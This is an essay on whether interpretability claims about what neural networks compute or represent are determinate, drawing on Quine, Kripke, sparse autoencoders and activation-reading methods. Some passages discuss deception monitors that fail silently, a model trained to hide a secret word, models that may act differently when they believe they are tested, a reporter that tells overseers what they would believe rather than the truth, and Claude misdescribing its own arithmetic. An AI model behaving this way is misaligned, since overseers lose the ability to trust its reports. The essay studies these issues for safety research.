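# Is there a fact about what a neural network computes? Indeterminacy in interpreting features and functions

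## What is being claimed when a network is interpreted

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why trained neural networks produce the outputs they do. In mechanistic interpretability, one part of that branch, researchers examine the numbers inside a network and try to say what procedure those numbers carry out. Chris Olah coined the name and first used it publicly in 2020, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024). An early definition compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is still used, but a trained network differs from a compiled program in that nobody wrote source code for it, so there is no original to recover.

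Researchers say that a network "computes addition", or that some pattern inside it "represents deception". These claims sound like descriptions of something already there. Does anything make one such claim right and its rivals wrong? Long before language models existed, philosophers asked much the same question about people's words and the rules people follow.

### Weights, activations, features and circuits

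A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing anything below zero with zero, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. In a language model, the first list encodes a piece of text, and the final output is a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The numbers used to multiply are called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them slightly, example after example, to improve the outputs, so no engineer chooses them one by one. The numbers passed from layer to layer are called activations, and they differ from input to input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

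Here is a network small enough to write out. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and it has two internal values, h₁ and h₂, and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = 1 − h₁ − h₂

On input (1, 1), both internal values are 0, so the output is 1. On input (1, 0), h₁ is 1, so the output is 0. The output is 1 exactly when the inputs match. The first two lines come from a larger hand-built network that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to explain what it takes to run an algorithm.

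An intervention means setting an internal value by hand and observing what changes downstream. Feed in (1, 1) again, but overwrite h₁ with 1 and let the rest of the arithmetic run. The output drops to 0, although the inputs still match. Someone who only watched the network would have learned that h₁ is sometimes active when the inputs differ. The intervention adds that the output depends on h₁, and in the direction one would expect if h₁ marks a mismatch. (When the new value is the one that the same part takes on some other input, researchers speak of an interchange intervention.)

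The same operation works on a commercial language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They then suppressed a group of activation patterns they had labelled "Texas" and switched on a group labelled "California", which they had found using a parallel sentence about Oakland. The model now answered Sacramento. This is decent evidence that the model reached its original answer at least partly by way of the state, though the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time.

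Researchers call patterns like the "Texas" one features. Single neurons often make poor units of study because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions in the space of activations, which are fixed proportions among many neurons. A feature is a neuron, direction or other pattern in the activations that researchers treat as standing for something, and this definition leaves open whether they are right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a feature for a concept as a geometric structure whose activation predicts the presence or expression of that concept and causally bears on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of a network's recoded activations a feature and leave it to further evidence whether it means anything. The second definition is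 better here because the first assumes part of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues named each feature after reading samples of text on which it was active, and they describe the short names as very rough. To their credit, they fixed the names before they measured what the interventions did.

A circuit is a part of the network that by itself reproduces some behaviour of the whole. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given "ABABA", some components find an earlier "A", others copy the letter that came after it, and the model predicts "B".

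### Function, algorithm and content

Interpretability papers make at least three kinds of claims, often in the same sentence. The first is about which function a network computes, meaning which output goes with which input, as in "given two numbers below 100, this network returns their sum." The second is about the algorithm, meaning the intermediate steps the network uses to compute that function, as in "it adds the last digits, carries if necessary, and then adds the tens." The third is about what an internal state represents, which philosophers call its content, as in "this feature represents deception."

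Knowing the function does not tell anyone the algorithm. The small network above returns 1 when its inputs match, and so does this one:

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2h

The two networks give the same output for all four possible inputs, but they compute it differently. One subtracts the inputs from each other, and each of its internal values marks a mismatch in one direction. The other adds the inputs and corrects the sum when both are 1, and none of its internal values marks a mismatch.

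Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they studied how it adds 36 and 59. They identified two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum as somewhere near 92, and the other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Both procedures give 95, so the correct answer doesn't show which one the model used, and in this case the model's own account didn't either.

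How different two algorithms are can depend on the level of detail at which they are described. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Earlier work had found networks that treat each number as the angle of a clock hand and add the angles. The 2023 paper reports that similar networks tend to use another method, which it calls Pizza, and that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention mechanism can switch it from one method to the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined both kinds of network and concluded that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical way of recovering a number from its remainders. These findings need not conflict, because they describe the networks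 at different levels of detail, and a claim about "the" algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies that level.

The algorithm also does not determine what its intermediate values represent. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit of logic gates with four inputs. One gate checks whether the first two inputs are equal, another checks the last two, and a final gate checks whether the two results agree. If the first two inputs stand for shapes and the last two for facial expressions, the second gate's value represents that two faces wear the same expression. If the inputs stand for coin tosses instead, that value represents that two coins landed alike, though the algorithm is the same. In this example, what the second gate's value represents depends on what the inputs represent, and Geiger and colleagues simply assume the latter.

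They also adopt a test for content from Harding's earlier work. An internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The last condition is the hardest to meet because it requires a standard of correctness, which measurements of the network don't provide.

Loose terminology makes it harder to see what an interpretation claims. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who has found a bridge feature in the first sense has found a pattern inside the model, but it is a further claim that the pattern represents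 the bridge.

### Underdetermination, non-identifiability and indeterminacy

A claim about a network can be in doubt for different reasons. One is underdetermination, which means that the available evidence does not decide between rival claims, though one of them may be true. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. The total rules out six oranges, but if the shopper bought some of each fruit, four combinations remain: one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. Looking in the bag would show which is right.

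Now suppose a bookkeeper has to reconstruct a basket from its total, and the rule accepts any basket whose prices add up to that total. Four baskets qualify. This is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations meet the stated criteria. It is a defect of the rule, and anyone can prove it by arithmetic before a single purchase is made. Rechecking the total will not resolve it, but a stricter rule will. The four baskets hold nine, eight, seven and six pieces of fruit, so a rule that also requires the correct number of items leaves only one answer.

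Finally, suppose that a camera filmed the whole visit. It shows the shopper leaving with three oranges and four apples after paying with one ten-dollar note. We could say that the first six dollars bought the oranges, or that the last six did, and the accounts would be consistent either way. A better camera wouldn't help, because the shopper paid with a single note. This is an example of indeterminacy, in which no fact decides between rival claims, even given all possible evidence. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that the meanings of words are indeterminate in this way, so there is no determinate meaning to discover. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that this is different from complaining that meanings are hard to discover.

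Plain underdetermination is common in interpretability. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model's refusals. If the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, researchers can claim that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes the refusals, they can claim that effect for the prompts they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. More experiments can narrow the gap between the evidence and these stronger claims.

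Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) study non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They ask whether the field's own criteria ever single out one explanation of a fixed behaviour. For them, an explanation has a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the part of the network that runs it). Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but differ in the what or the where. The condition about simplifying keeps harmless differences of detail, like the one between the Pizza method and the Chinese Remainder Theorem, from counting as conflicts.

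A tie between incompatible explanations is enough to show non-identifiability. It shows indeterminacy only if no better criterion would give a good reason to prefer one of them. Much of the dispute over interpretation is about whether such a criterion exists.

### Full access

Quine's imagined translator has only a speaker's behaviour from which to interpret an unknown language, so a sceptic about Quine's conclusion can always suspect that the missing fact is in the speaker's head, where the translator cannot observe it. A neural network has no such hidden place, because every weight and activation can be read and changed. Geiger and colleagues imagine brain scientists who could record neural activity in any detail and alter it with unlimited precision, and recall that many authors have argued that even those scientists might remain far from understanding thought. They observe that people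 who study artificial networks are often in that position already. A company that keeps its model's weights private stops outsiders from examining the facts but does not change them.

If an interpretation is still in doubt when we know all of a network's weights and activations, lack of access cannot be the reason. Networks are therefore an unusually clean test of arguments that philosophers had made about people.

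The test is cleaner for small networks than for large ones. Even with full access to a large network, researchers have only enough computing power to try some of the possible inputs and interventions. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the method studies a substitute model with 30 million features, which captures the original only in part. Much of what remains unclear about Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model they studied, may be ordinary ignorance. Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation and check it. If several explanations tie in such a network, the tie must come from the criteria or from the absence of any fact about which explanation is right.

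### What hangs on the answer

Suppose a developer finds a feature that is active on every test passage in which somebody deceives somebody, and connects an alarm to it. The feature may stand for deception, but it may instead stand for false statements or for talk about lying. These occur together in the test passages, but not always elsewhere. If a model misleads a user with sentences that are each true, the alarm may not go off. Barez and colleagues list this among the silent failures of such monitors, because nothing indicates that the feature has stopped tracking its concept. They add that failing to find "deception circuits" in a substitute model does not show that the original has none.

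If the content of the feature is merely underdetermined, the developer needs better test passages and could start with true statements that mislead. If it is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether the silent alarm missed a case of deception or correctly indicated that something else was absent. The developer could still find out when the alarm goes off, but might have to settle for that.

Two sceptical arguments and three replies dominate the debate. The first argument, modelled on Quine's, is that nothing fixes which concept a feature stands for. The second, modelled on Saul Kripke's work on rule-following, is that nothing fixes which function a network computes, because even if a network seems to add, some function other than addition also matches every sum it has computed so far. Geiger and colleagues reply that causal structure settles which algorithm a network runs. Other philosophers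 think the content of a network's states depends on factors outside the network, such as its training, environment and use. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and would judge interpretations by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention.

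## The argument that nothing fixes which concept a feature stands for

Quine made his case about people, in the book *Word and Object* (1960) and then in the essay *Ontological Relativity* (1968). He imagined a linguist translating a language that nobody has translated before, without an interpreter, a dictionary or knowledge of any related language. He called this radical translation. He thought it would show what meaning amounts to, because anyone can observe all the evidence the linguist has.

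### The linguist and the rabbit

A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. To test it, she says "Gavagai?" when the next rabbit appears, and again when an owl appears, and notes whether he agrees. (She must already have guessed which of his words means yes.) After enough tests, she can be confident that the sights that make him agree to "Gavagai" would make her agree to "Lo, a rabbit". Quine says that two such sentences have the same stimulus meaning, and he accepts translating one as the other.

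His doubt is about the word inside the sentence. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a second linguist suspects that these people believe in parts but not in whole objects, so he writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is an undetached part of one, so both linguists predict the same answers. A third could write "rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

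The linguist could ask a speaker, but she would first have to translate "is the same as". Suppose she points to the ear, then to the foot, and asks, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes seems to rule out parts, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But her rival translates the phrase she used for "is the same as" as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and on his reading the answer should also be yes.

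One odd entry in a dictionary can make up for another, so the competitors are complete schemes, which Quine calls translation manuals. His thesis is that rival manuals can fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still give different accounts of what they mean. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, adds the condition that each manual works by itself, but a translator who switches between two of them will generally get things wrong. Without that condition, the manuals might differ only in wording.

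Quine came to prefer an argument about whole sentences. Suppose two scientific theories, A and B, agree about everything observable and disagree about the rest. Two linguists who both believe A match all of the native's sentences about observable things with their own. One then interprets him as believing A and the other as believing B, and nothing he could say would prove either linguist wrong. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that the argument works only if the facts about how to match those observation sentences are the only facts about translation, and that anyone who grants this has already conceded indeterminacy, without needing A and B. That seems right, so the argument depends almost entirely on Quine's view of which facts count. Quine thought that the physical facts fix all the facts there are, and that the physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about what people would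 say and do in observable circumstances.

George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains why Quine concludes that there is no right answer rather than that the answer is hidden. For Quine, to say that a foreign word refers to rabbits is only to say that a good translation manual pairs it with our word "rabbit", not to report a further relation between the word and the animal. So if two equally good manuals translate the word differently, no further fact makes one of them correct. George also points out that this argument combines two claims, since someone could agree that reference is relative to a manual and still think that only one manual is good.

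### Proxy functions

A second version of Quine's argument that reference is inscrutable uses proxy functions instead of his rabbit example. A proxy function assigns every object a proxy, which is also an object, and never assigns the same proxy to two objects. For example, a language might have three names and three predicates, and a proxy function might send the Golden Gate Bridge to the Brooklyn Bridge, the Brooklyn Bridge to the Eiffel Tower, and the Eiffel Tower to the Golden Gate Bridge. We can then reinterpret the whole vocabulary so that each name stands for the proxy of what it used to name, and each predicate is true of the proxies of whatever it used to be true of.

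| Expression | Ordinary scheme | Shifted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Golden Gate" | Golden Gate Bridge | Brooklyn Bridge |
| "Brooklyn" | Brooklyn Bridge | Eiffel Tower |
| "Eiffel" | Eiffel Tower | Golden Gate Bridge |
| "is a bridge" | Golden Gate Bridge, Brooklyn Bridge | Brooklyn Bridge, Eiffel Tower |
| "is in California" | Golden Gate Bridge | Brooklyn Bridge |
| "is older than" | Brooklyn Bridge – Eiffel Tower; Brooklyn Bridge – Golden Gate Bridge; Eiffel Tower – Golden Gate Bridge | Eiffel Tower – Golden Gate Bridge; Eiffel Tower – Brooklyn Bridge; Golden Gate Bridge – Brooklyn Bridge |

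"Golden Gate is in California" is true on the ordinary scheme. On the shifted scheme, "Golden Gate" stands for the Brooklyn Bridge and "is in California" is true of that bridge, so the sentence is still true. "Eiffel is a bridge" is false on both schemes. The language has fifteen simple sentences, six with one name and nine with two, and each has the same truth value on both schemes.

This happens with any vocabulary. If r(a) is what the name a stands for, E(P) is the set of things that the predicate P is true of, and f is the proxy function, then r(a) belongs to E(P) exactly when f(r(a)) belongs to f(E(P)), because f never sends two objects to the same place. However many sentences two people agree about, their agreement won't fix what the names stand for. Bostrom's condition also holds. With the shifted name and the ordinary predicate, the first sentence means that the Brooklyn Bridge is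 in California.

Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, argues that the two schemes are not equally good. Spelled out, the shifted translation of "Golden Gate is in California" is something like "the proxy of the Golden Gate Bridge is the proxy of something in California". Someone who became convinced that the Brooklyn Bridge never existed would still accept the plain sentence but would reject the spelled-out one, because she would think the Golden Gate Bridge's proxy doesn't exist. The spelled-out sentence also supports extra inferences, such as that something is a proxy. The plain translation therefore fits the evidence better, on Quine's own account of that evidence. The objection makes the proxy argument much less persuasive, but it doesn't explain what makes the name refer to the bridge.

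### Rival labels for one feature

Labelling a feature looks a lot like the linguist's first attempts at translation. Researchers collect the passages on which the feature is most active, work out what the passages have in common, and write that down as the label. They often use another language model to read the passages.

Many of the features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to represent a model's activations with a few active features out of many, and to rebuild the activations from those few. The best-known example is a feature that was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. It came from an SAE with 34 million features that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) recounts that when the researchers forced this feature to stay strongly active,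 the model talked about nothing else and even described itself as the bridge.

Suppose that researchers have a feature like this one and have looked only at ordinary passages about the bridge. Plenty of labels fit.

| Rival labels | Test that separates them |
|---|---|
| The words "Golden Gate Bridge" / the bridge | A description of the bridge that never names it |
| The bridge / San Francisco landmarks | A passage about Alcatraz |
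| The bridge / the bridge, except where the topic is its tolls | A passage about the tolls |
| The text has mentioned the bridge / the next words should concern it | Switch the feature on in unrelated text and read what the model writes |
| The bridge / the undetached parts of the bridge | None |
| The bridge / its proxy, with every other label shifted to match | None |

SAEs do learn features like those in the third pair, even though the pair looks contrived. Training penalizes an SAE for each active feature. If it already has a feature for the name "Lily", it can reduce the penalty slightly by learning "women's names that aren't Lily" instead of "women's names", so that only one feature is active when Lily appears. Grindrod discusses this as a known problem called feature absorption. A researcher whose sample had no Lilys would choose the wrong label and see no sign of the error.

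He also gives a real example of a label that fits poorly on closer inspection. A feature from an earlier SAE was weakly active on the word "growing" in "growing grim in the mouth", a phrase from *Moby Dick*. A language model had labelled the feature as marking physical actions that involve force or effort, which hardly describes growing grim. The passages that activate the feature most strongly include "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", and Grindrod suggests that it really marks verbs whose subject or object is a part of the body. Both labels fit the flexed knees, but the original fits the eyes poorly because fluttering them shut takes very little effort.

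All of this is ordinary underdetermination rather than indeterminacy, because more text would resolve it. The same goes for an image classifier that labelled snowy scenes as wolves because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. A photograph of a wolf on grass would show whether the classifier was responding to the wolf or the snow. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, presents this case as Quine's inscrutability of reference, with the machine in the place of the linguist, but Quine's problem is different because no photograph could distinguish a wolf from its undetached parts.

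The proxy row works only because a language model takes in words and puts out words. To read the feature as standing for the Brooklyn Bridge, one must also read the words "Golden Gate Bridge" in the prompt as standing for the Brooklyn Bridge, and reinterpret the rest of the language in the same way. This doesn't affect a label about the text itself, such as "the word 'bridge' occurs here", because that label makes no claim about bridges. For the labels it does affect, George explains that, on Quine's view, our own word "bridge" trivially refers to bridges, because we can't step outside our language to doubt it. A researcher who writes English labels is working inside English, and so has no use for a translation manual that reinterprets the whole language at once.

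### Role, weights and neighbours

We can do better than reading passages by asking what the feature does. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, adopt an openly behaviourist view on which an SAE feature gets its meaning from the causal chain it belongs to, from prompt to output. They studied how Pythia-70M, a small model, chooses between "is" and "are", and found features that they call "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". Removing these features from plural subjects made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to singular subjects made it produce plural ones. The corresponding "singular" features were less effective, so the model seems to mark plurals and treat everything else as singular by default. The results were similar in two larger models.

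Passages alone would have suggested two equal and opposite features. Some other features were active on plural nouns but made no difference to the verb when the researchers altered them, so "plural" would be a fair description of when those features are active but a poor guide to what they do. Yet a feature's causal role doesn't fully determine which concept it stands for either. Solinsky and Pakhomov admit that one could build a model that turns gibberish into gibberish by some inscrutable logic, and such a model would also have plenty of causal chains. This chain is about plurals because an English speaker can read both its input and its output.

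They also give an example of how arbitrary the numbers that encode a concept can be. Suppose that a network encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). With matching changes to its weights, it could encode them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) and behave exactly as before, as long as it only multiplies and adds. This resembles a proxy function, except that it changes the codes rather than the things they stand for. Real networks also contain steps like replacing negative numbers with zero, which make some codings more convenient than others, so the freedom is smaller in practice.

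Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, label features from their weights, without using any passages. An SAE feature has two sets of weights, one that determines which activations switch it on and one that determines what it adds to the activations when it is on. They compare the first set with the model's codes for input words and the second with its codes for output words. If the ten best-matching words are closely related, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "chilled", they count the feature as semantic. On the output side, about a quarter of the features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models passed this test, though that share depends on the thresholds chosen. To check the method, they paired features that had passed with features of equal size that had not, and switched off each one on the same passages. Switching off the feature that had passed had the larger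 effect on the predicted word in 88 to 100 per cent of the pairs, depending on the layer and model.

In a third model, Llama 3.1, features in the early layers matched input words but hardly any output words, and features in the late layers did the reverse. This counts against the idea that a feature stands for a single concept. A feature can have one good description for what activates it and another for what it promotes, so a single label would either omit one or blur the two. Most features in the Gemma models did not match a coherent group of words, so this method could not name them. They may have a function, such as steering the model's attention, that no concept captures.

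Grindrod proposes that features get their content from their neighbours. Language models store words as points in a space where similar words lie close together, and he and others have argued that this embodies a form of holism, the view that an expression's meaning comes from its relations to other expressions. SAE features seem to threaten that view, because "king" might just be a sum of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, in which case its meaning would not depend on its neighbours. Grindrod replies by comparing features to strips of printed words. If every English word were printed on its own sheet and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable and we could rebuild the words from a stock of them, but nobody would think the columns were parts of the words' meanings. Likewise, he argues, an SAE's ability to rebuild activations from features doesn't show that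 the features are parts of meanings.

The features themselves don't look like basic ingredients either. In a random sample from a Gemma model, Grindrod found one for references to salt, one for the "namespace" keyword in computer code and one for aviation regulations and pilot credentials. Larger SAEs move further from basic ingredients, because SAEs are trained to keep few features active, and a single feature for *blue square* can replace *blue* and *square*. Grindrod concludes that features are on a par with words, as nodes in the same network of similarities. One difficulty he sees is that a continuous space has a further direction between any two features, but there is presumably no third concept halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning*. His picture works only if the network is made of separate nodes.

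Holism makes some rival labels harder to defend. Someone who relabels the bridge feature "San Francisco landmarks" has to explain why the feature has the nearest neighbours it has. But a proxy function preserves every relation among the nodes, so relations alone can't tie any node to a thing in the world. Relations alone also can't distinguish two nodes if swapping them would leave the pattern unchanged. Grindrod claims only to describe the picture of meaning built into language models, and leaves open whether it is the right one.

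### Machines that write the manual

Researchers have also begun to train language models to do the linguist's job. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues insert activations from one model into reserved positions in another model's prompt and ask a question about them in English. They train this second model, the oracle, on questions whose answers they already know, such as which words came just before or after, what the system prompt said, or whether a statement is true of the text. Then they test it on different tasks, including recovering a secret word from a model they had trained to hide it. Recovering the word is good evidence that the oracle reads something in the activations, because the word does not appear in the text. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because a fine-tuned oracle can have blind spots for particular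 concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced a method that needs no list of questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A verbaliser turns an activation into English, and a reconstructor turns the English back into an activation. Both began as copies of the model under study. The researchers first trained them on activations, each paired with a summary, written by Claude, of the text that had led up to it. They then used reinforcement learning to train the two together so that the rebuilt activation came as close as possible to the original.

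This is a very clear example of a translation manual, and Quine's problem arises in its training objective. If V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor, an activation h is rebuilt as R(V(h)). Let π be any one-to-one recoding of English passages. Suppose we replace V with a verbaliser that applies π to its output, and R with a reconstructor that undoes π before rebuilding the activation. The rebuilt activation is the same as before, and so is the score. In 1995, Bostrom described a program that translates German perfectly except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. A verbaliser that adds the same prefix, paired with a reconstructor that ignores it, would score as well as an accurate verbaliser, even though it would deny everything it should assert.

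So the score cannot give the descriptions their apparent English meaning. That meaning has to come from Claude's summaries and the English that both copies already knew at the start. The evidence fits this. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions make plainly false claims about the input text, and that the rate of false claims does not fall as training goes on. A description can also identify an activation without describing it well. In 95.7 per cent of cases, an earlier system of the same family could pick the right activation out of 1,000 from the description alone, but simple classifiers that read the activations directly were better at sorting them into categories, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts.

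The method has still had practical success. On an auditing benchmark where AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, agents with access to these descriptions did better than agents without. This shows that the descriptions carry useful information, but it doesn't test each sentence in them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses the case where the verbaliser describes a model as believing it is being tested. The reported checks don't rule out other readings, because a state that marked the prompt as artificial-looking or as having a benchmark's format would respond in the same way to the same manipulations. An obvious next step would be to put real requests into benchmark format and disguise real tests as messy everyday requests. As in the third or fourth row of the bridge table, the question has an answer but would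 take a lot of work to settle, and the stakes are higher here than with bridges.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, identified a pitfall in training such a translator. Their report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after any given series of actions. The owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, which the cameras may not reveal. So they train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions about the vault. The training answers come from people who watch the video and say what happened.

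Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator uses the predictor's state to work out what is happening to the diamond, and reports that. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that instead. The two give the same answers as long as the people judge correctly. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera with a picture of the diamond on it. The predictor has to keep track of the screen to forecast the video, so the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator answers that it is safe, because a viewer would think so.

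More training examples help only if the judges answer them correctly, and in the worrying cases no judge could. Careless judging makes the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces the judges' mistakes and so fits the training answers better than the honest reporter does.

The trap may apply to natural language autoencoders. A verbaliser trained on summaries of the preceding text could recover that text from the activation and then write what a sensible reader would say about it. In most passages, that will match what the model has computed. Results like the one with the secret word are evidence against the extreme version of this worry, at least for activation oracles, but a translator could still read the activations in some cases and report what a reader would infer from the text in others.

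This differs from the case of the rabbit because the diamond is either in the vault or not, so there is a fact about whether a reporter's answer is true, even though the training answers fit more than one reporter. Quine's question still applies to the predictor's state. The direct translator can exist only if something in that state corresponds to the diamond's being in the vault, and Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that a predictor might model the world in terms that don't match ours. If two equally good translations of its state into talk of diamonds disagree about some case, then "report what the predictor knows" has no single meaning there.

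### Chomsky, Evans and Lewis

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had only restated the familiar point that every theory goes beyond its evidence. Nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables or trees, and Chomsky saw no reason to treat translation differently. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point, because the choice between translation manuals remains open even after we have chosen a theory of the physical world and treated everything in it as settled.

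For people this is hard to judge, because Quine counts only behaviour and Chomsky thinks there is more to a speaker than that. With a network we can look inside, which helps a great deal. Interventions showed that the "singular" features affected the verb less than the "plural" ones did, which no collection of passages could have shown, and tests or interventions separate the first four pairs in the bridge table. On the labels that people actually disagree about, Chomsky looks right. Quine's view still holds for the last two rows, where the complete set of weights doesn't favour either label. Bostrom distinguished large-scale from fine-grained indeterminacy and suspected that human language has little of the large-scale kind. So far we have no reason to think that features have more.

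Another common objection to Quine doesn't apply to networks. Several philosophers have found it absurd that there is no fact about what I mean by my own words, since I surely know what I mean. Nobody has shown that a network has similar authority about what its features stand for. Claude, for example, explained its own addition by describing a method that the researchers did not find it using.

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, replied to Quine in *Identity and Predication* (1975) by looking at how words combine. Suppose that the natives also have a word for white. They agree to "white gavagai" when a rabbit is white all over, but not when a brown rabbit has a white tail. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, the tail would be a white gavagai and they should agree. A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can say that "white" here means "belonging to a white rabbit", but the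 natives also use the word for huts and clouds, and he will need another special meaning for each. His manual can be made to fit, but it no longer explains how people who have learned two words separately understand them together the first time. Defenders of Quine reply that a strange manual still counts as a manual, and ask what stops the natives from having strange beliefs. Evans would say that the purpose of assigning references to words was to explain the natives' competence.

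This reply partly carries over to networks. It needs something that behaves like predication, where one element picks out a thing and another describes it. Lindsey and colleagues' swap of "Texas" for "California" comes fairly close, since the rest of the computation went on to the new state's capital. That is a reason to label the feature with a state rather than with some loose association of Dallas. But if *red*, *grey*, *bridge* and *tower* are all active, a list of active features doesn't show whether the bridge or the tower is red. To use Evans's argument against "undetached bridge parts", researchers would have to find the machinery that joins *red* to *bridge* and show that it treats the bridge as a whole.

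The American philosopher David Lewis gave a different answer in the 1980s, partly in response to Hilary Putnam's related version of the proxy argument. He held that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities among things. "Is a bridge, or is the proxy of one" does not mark such a similarity. The right interpretation is the one that best combines fit with what speakers say and naturalness in the things it takes them to be talking about. By this standard, rabbits are a better interpretation than rabbit stages, and proxies are the worst. Since naturalness depends on the world and not on the speaker, it shouldn't matter that a network isn't a speaker.

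It is unclear which properties are natural *for a network*. Lewis measured naturalness by closeness to fundamental physics, and bridges, sarcasm and deception are all far from that. A language model's world consists of text, and its features include ones for a keyword in computer code and for the word "the", which are not especially natural on Lewis's scale. Naturalness also can't overrule the tests. "Women's names" is a more natural property than "women's names that aren't Lily", but for some features it is the wrong label. Naturalness can break ties between labels that fit equally well, as in the last two rows of the table, but only for someone who already accepts that there is a preferred way to divide up the world.

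## The argument that nothing fixes which function a network computes

The philosopher Saul Kripke set out his argument about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). John McDowell and others think Kripke misread Wittgenstein, but philosophers have continued to discuss the argument for its own sake. Kripke's sceptic allows every fact about a person as evidence, inside or out, whereas Quine allowed his linguist only behaviour. The sceptic's position is therefore closer to that of a researcher who can read all of a network's weights.

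### 68 + 57

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (Everybody has some limit of this kind, and Kripke picked a low one for convenience.) Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic tells him that he should have answered 5 if he wanted to go on using "plus" as he always had. In the past, she suggests, he meant a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

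x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Jones has done fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what made it true that Jones meant plus. She grants him a perfect memory and complete access to his own mind. On the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) follows, these concessions make the question whether such a fact exists, rather than whether Jones can know it. If Jones still can't find the fact, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one.

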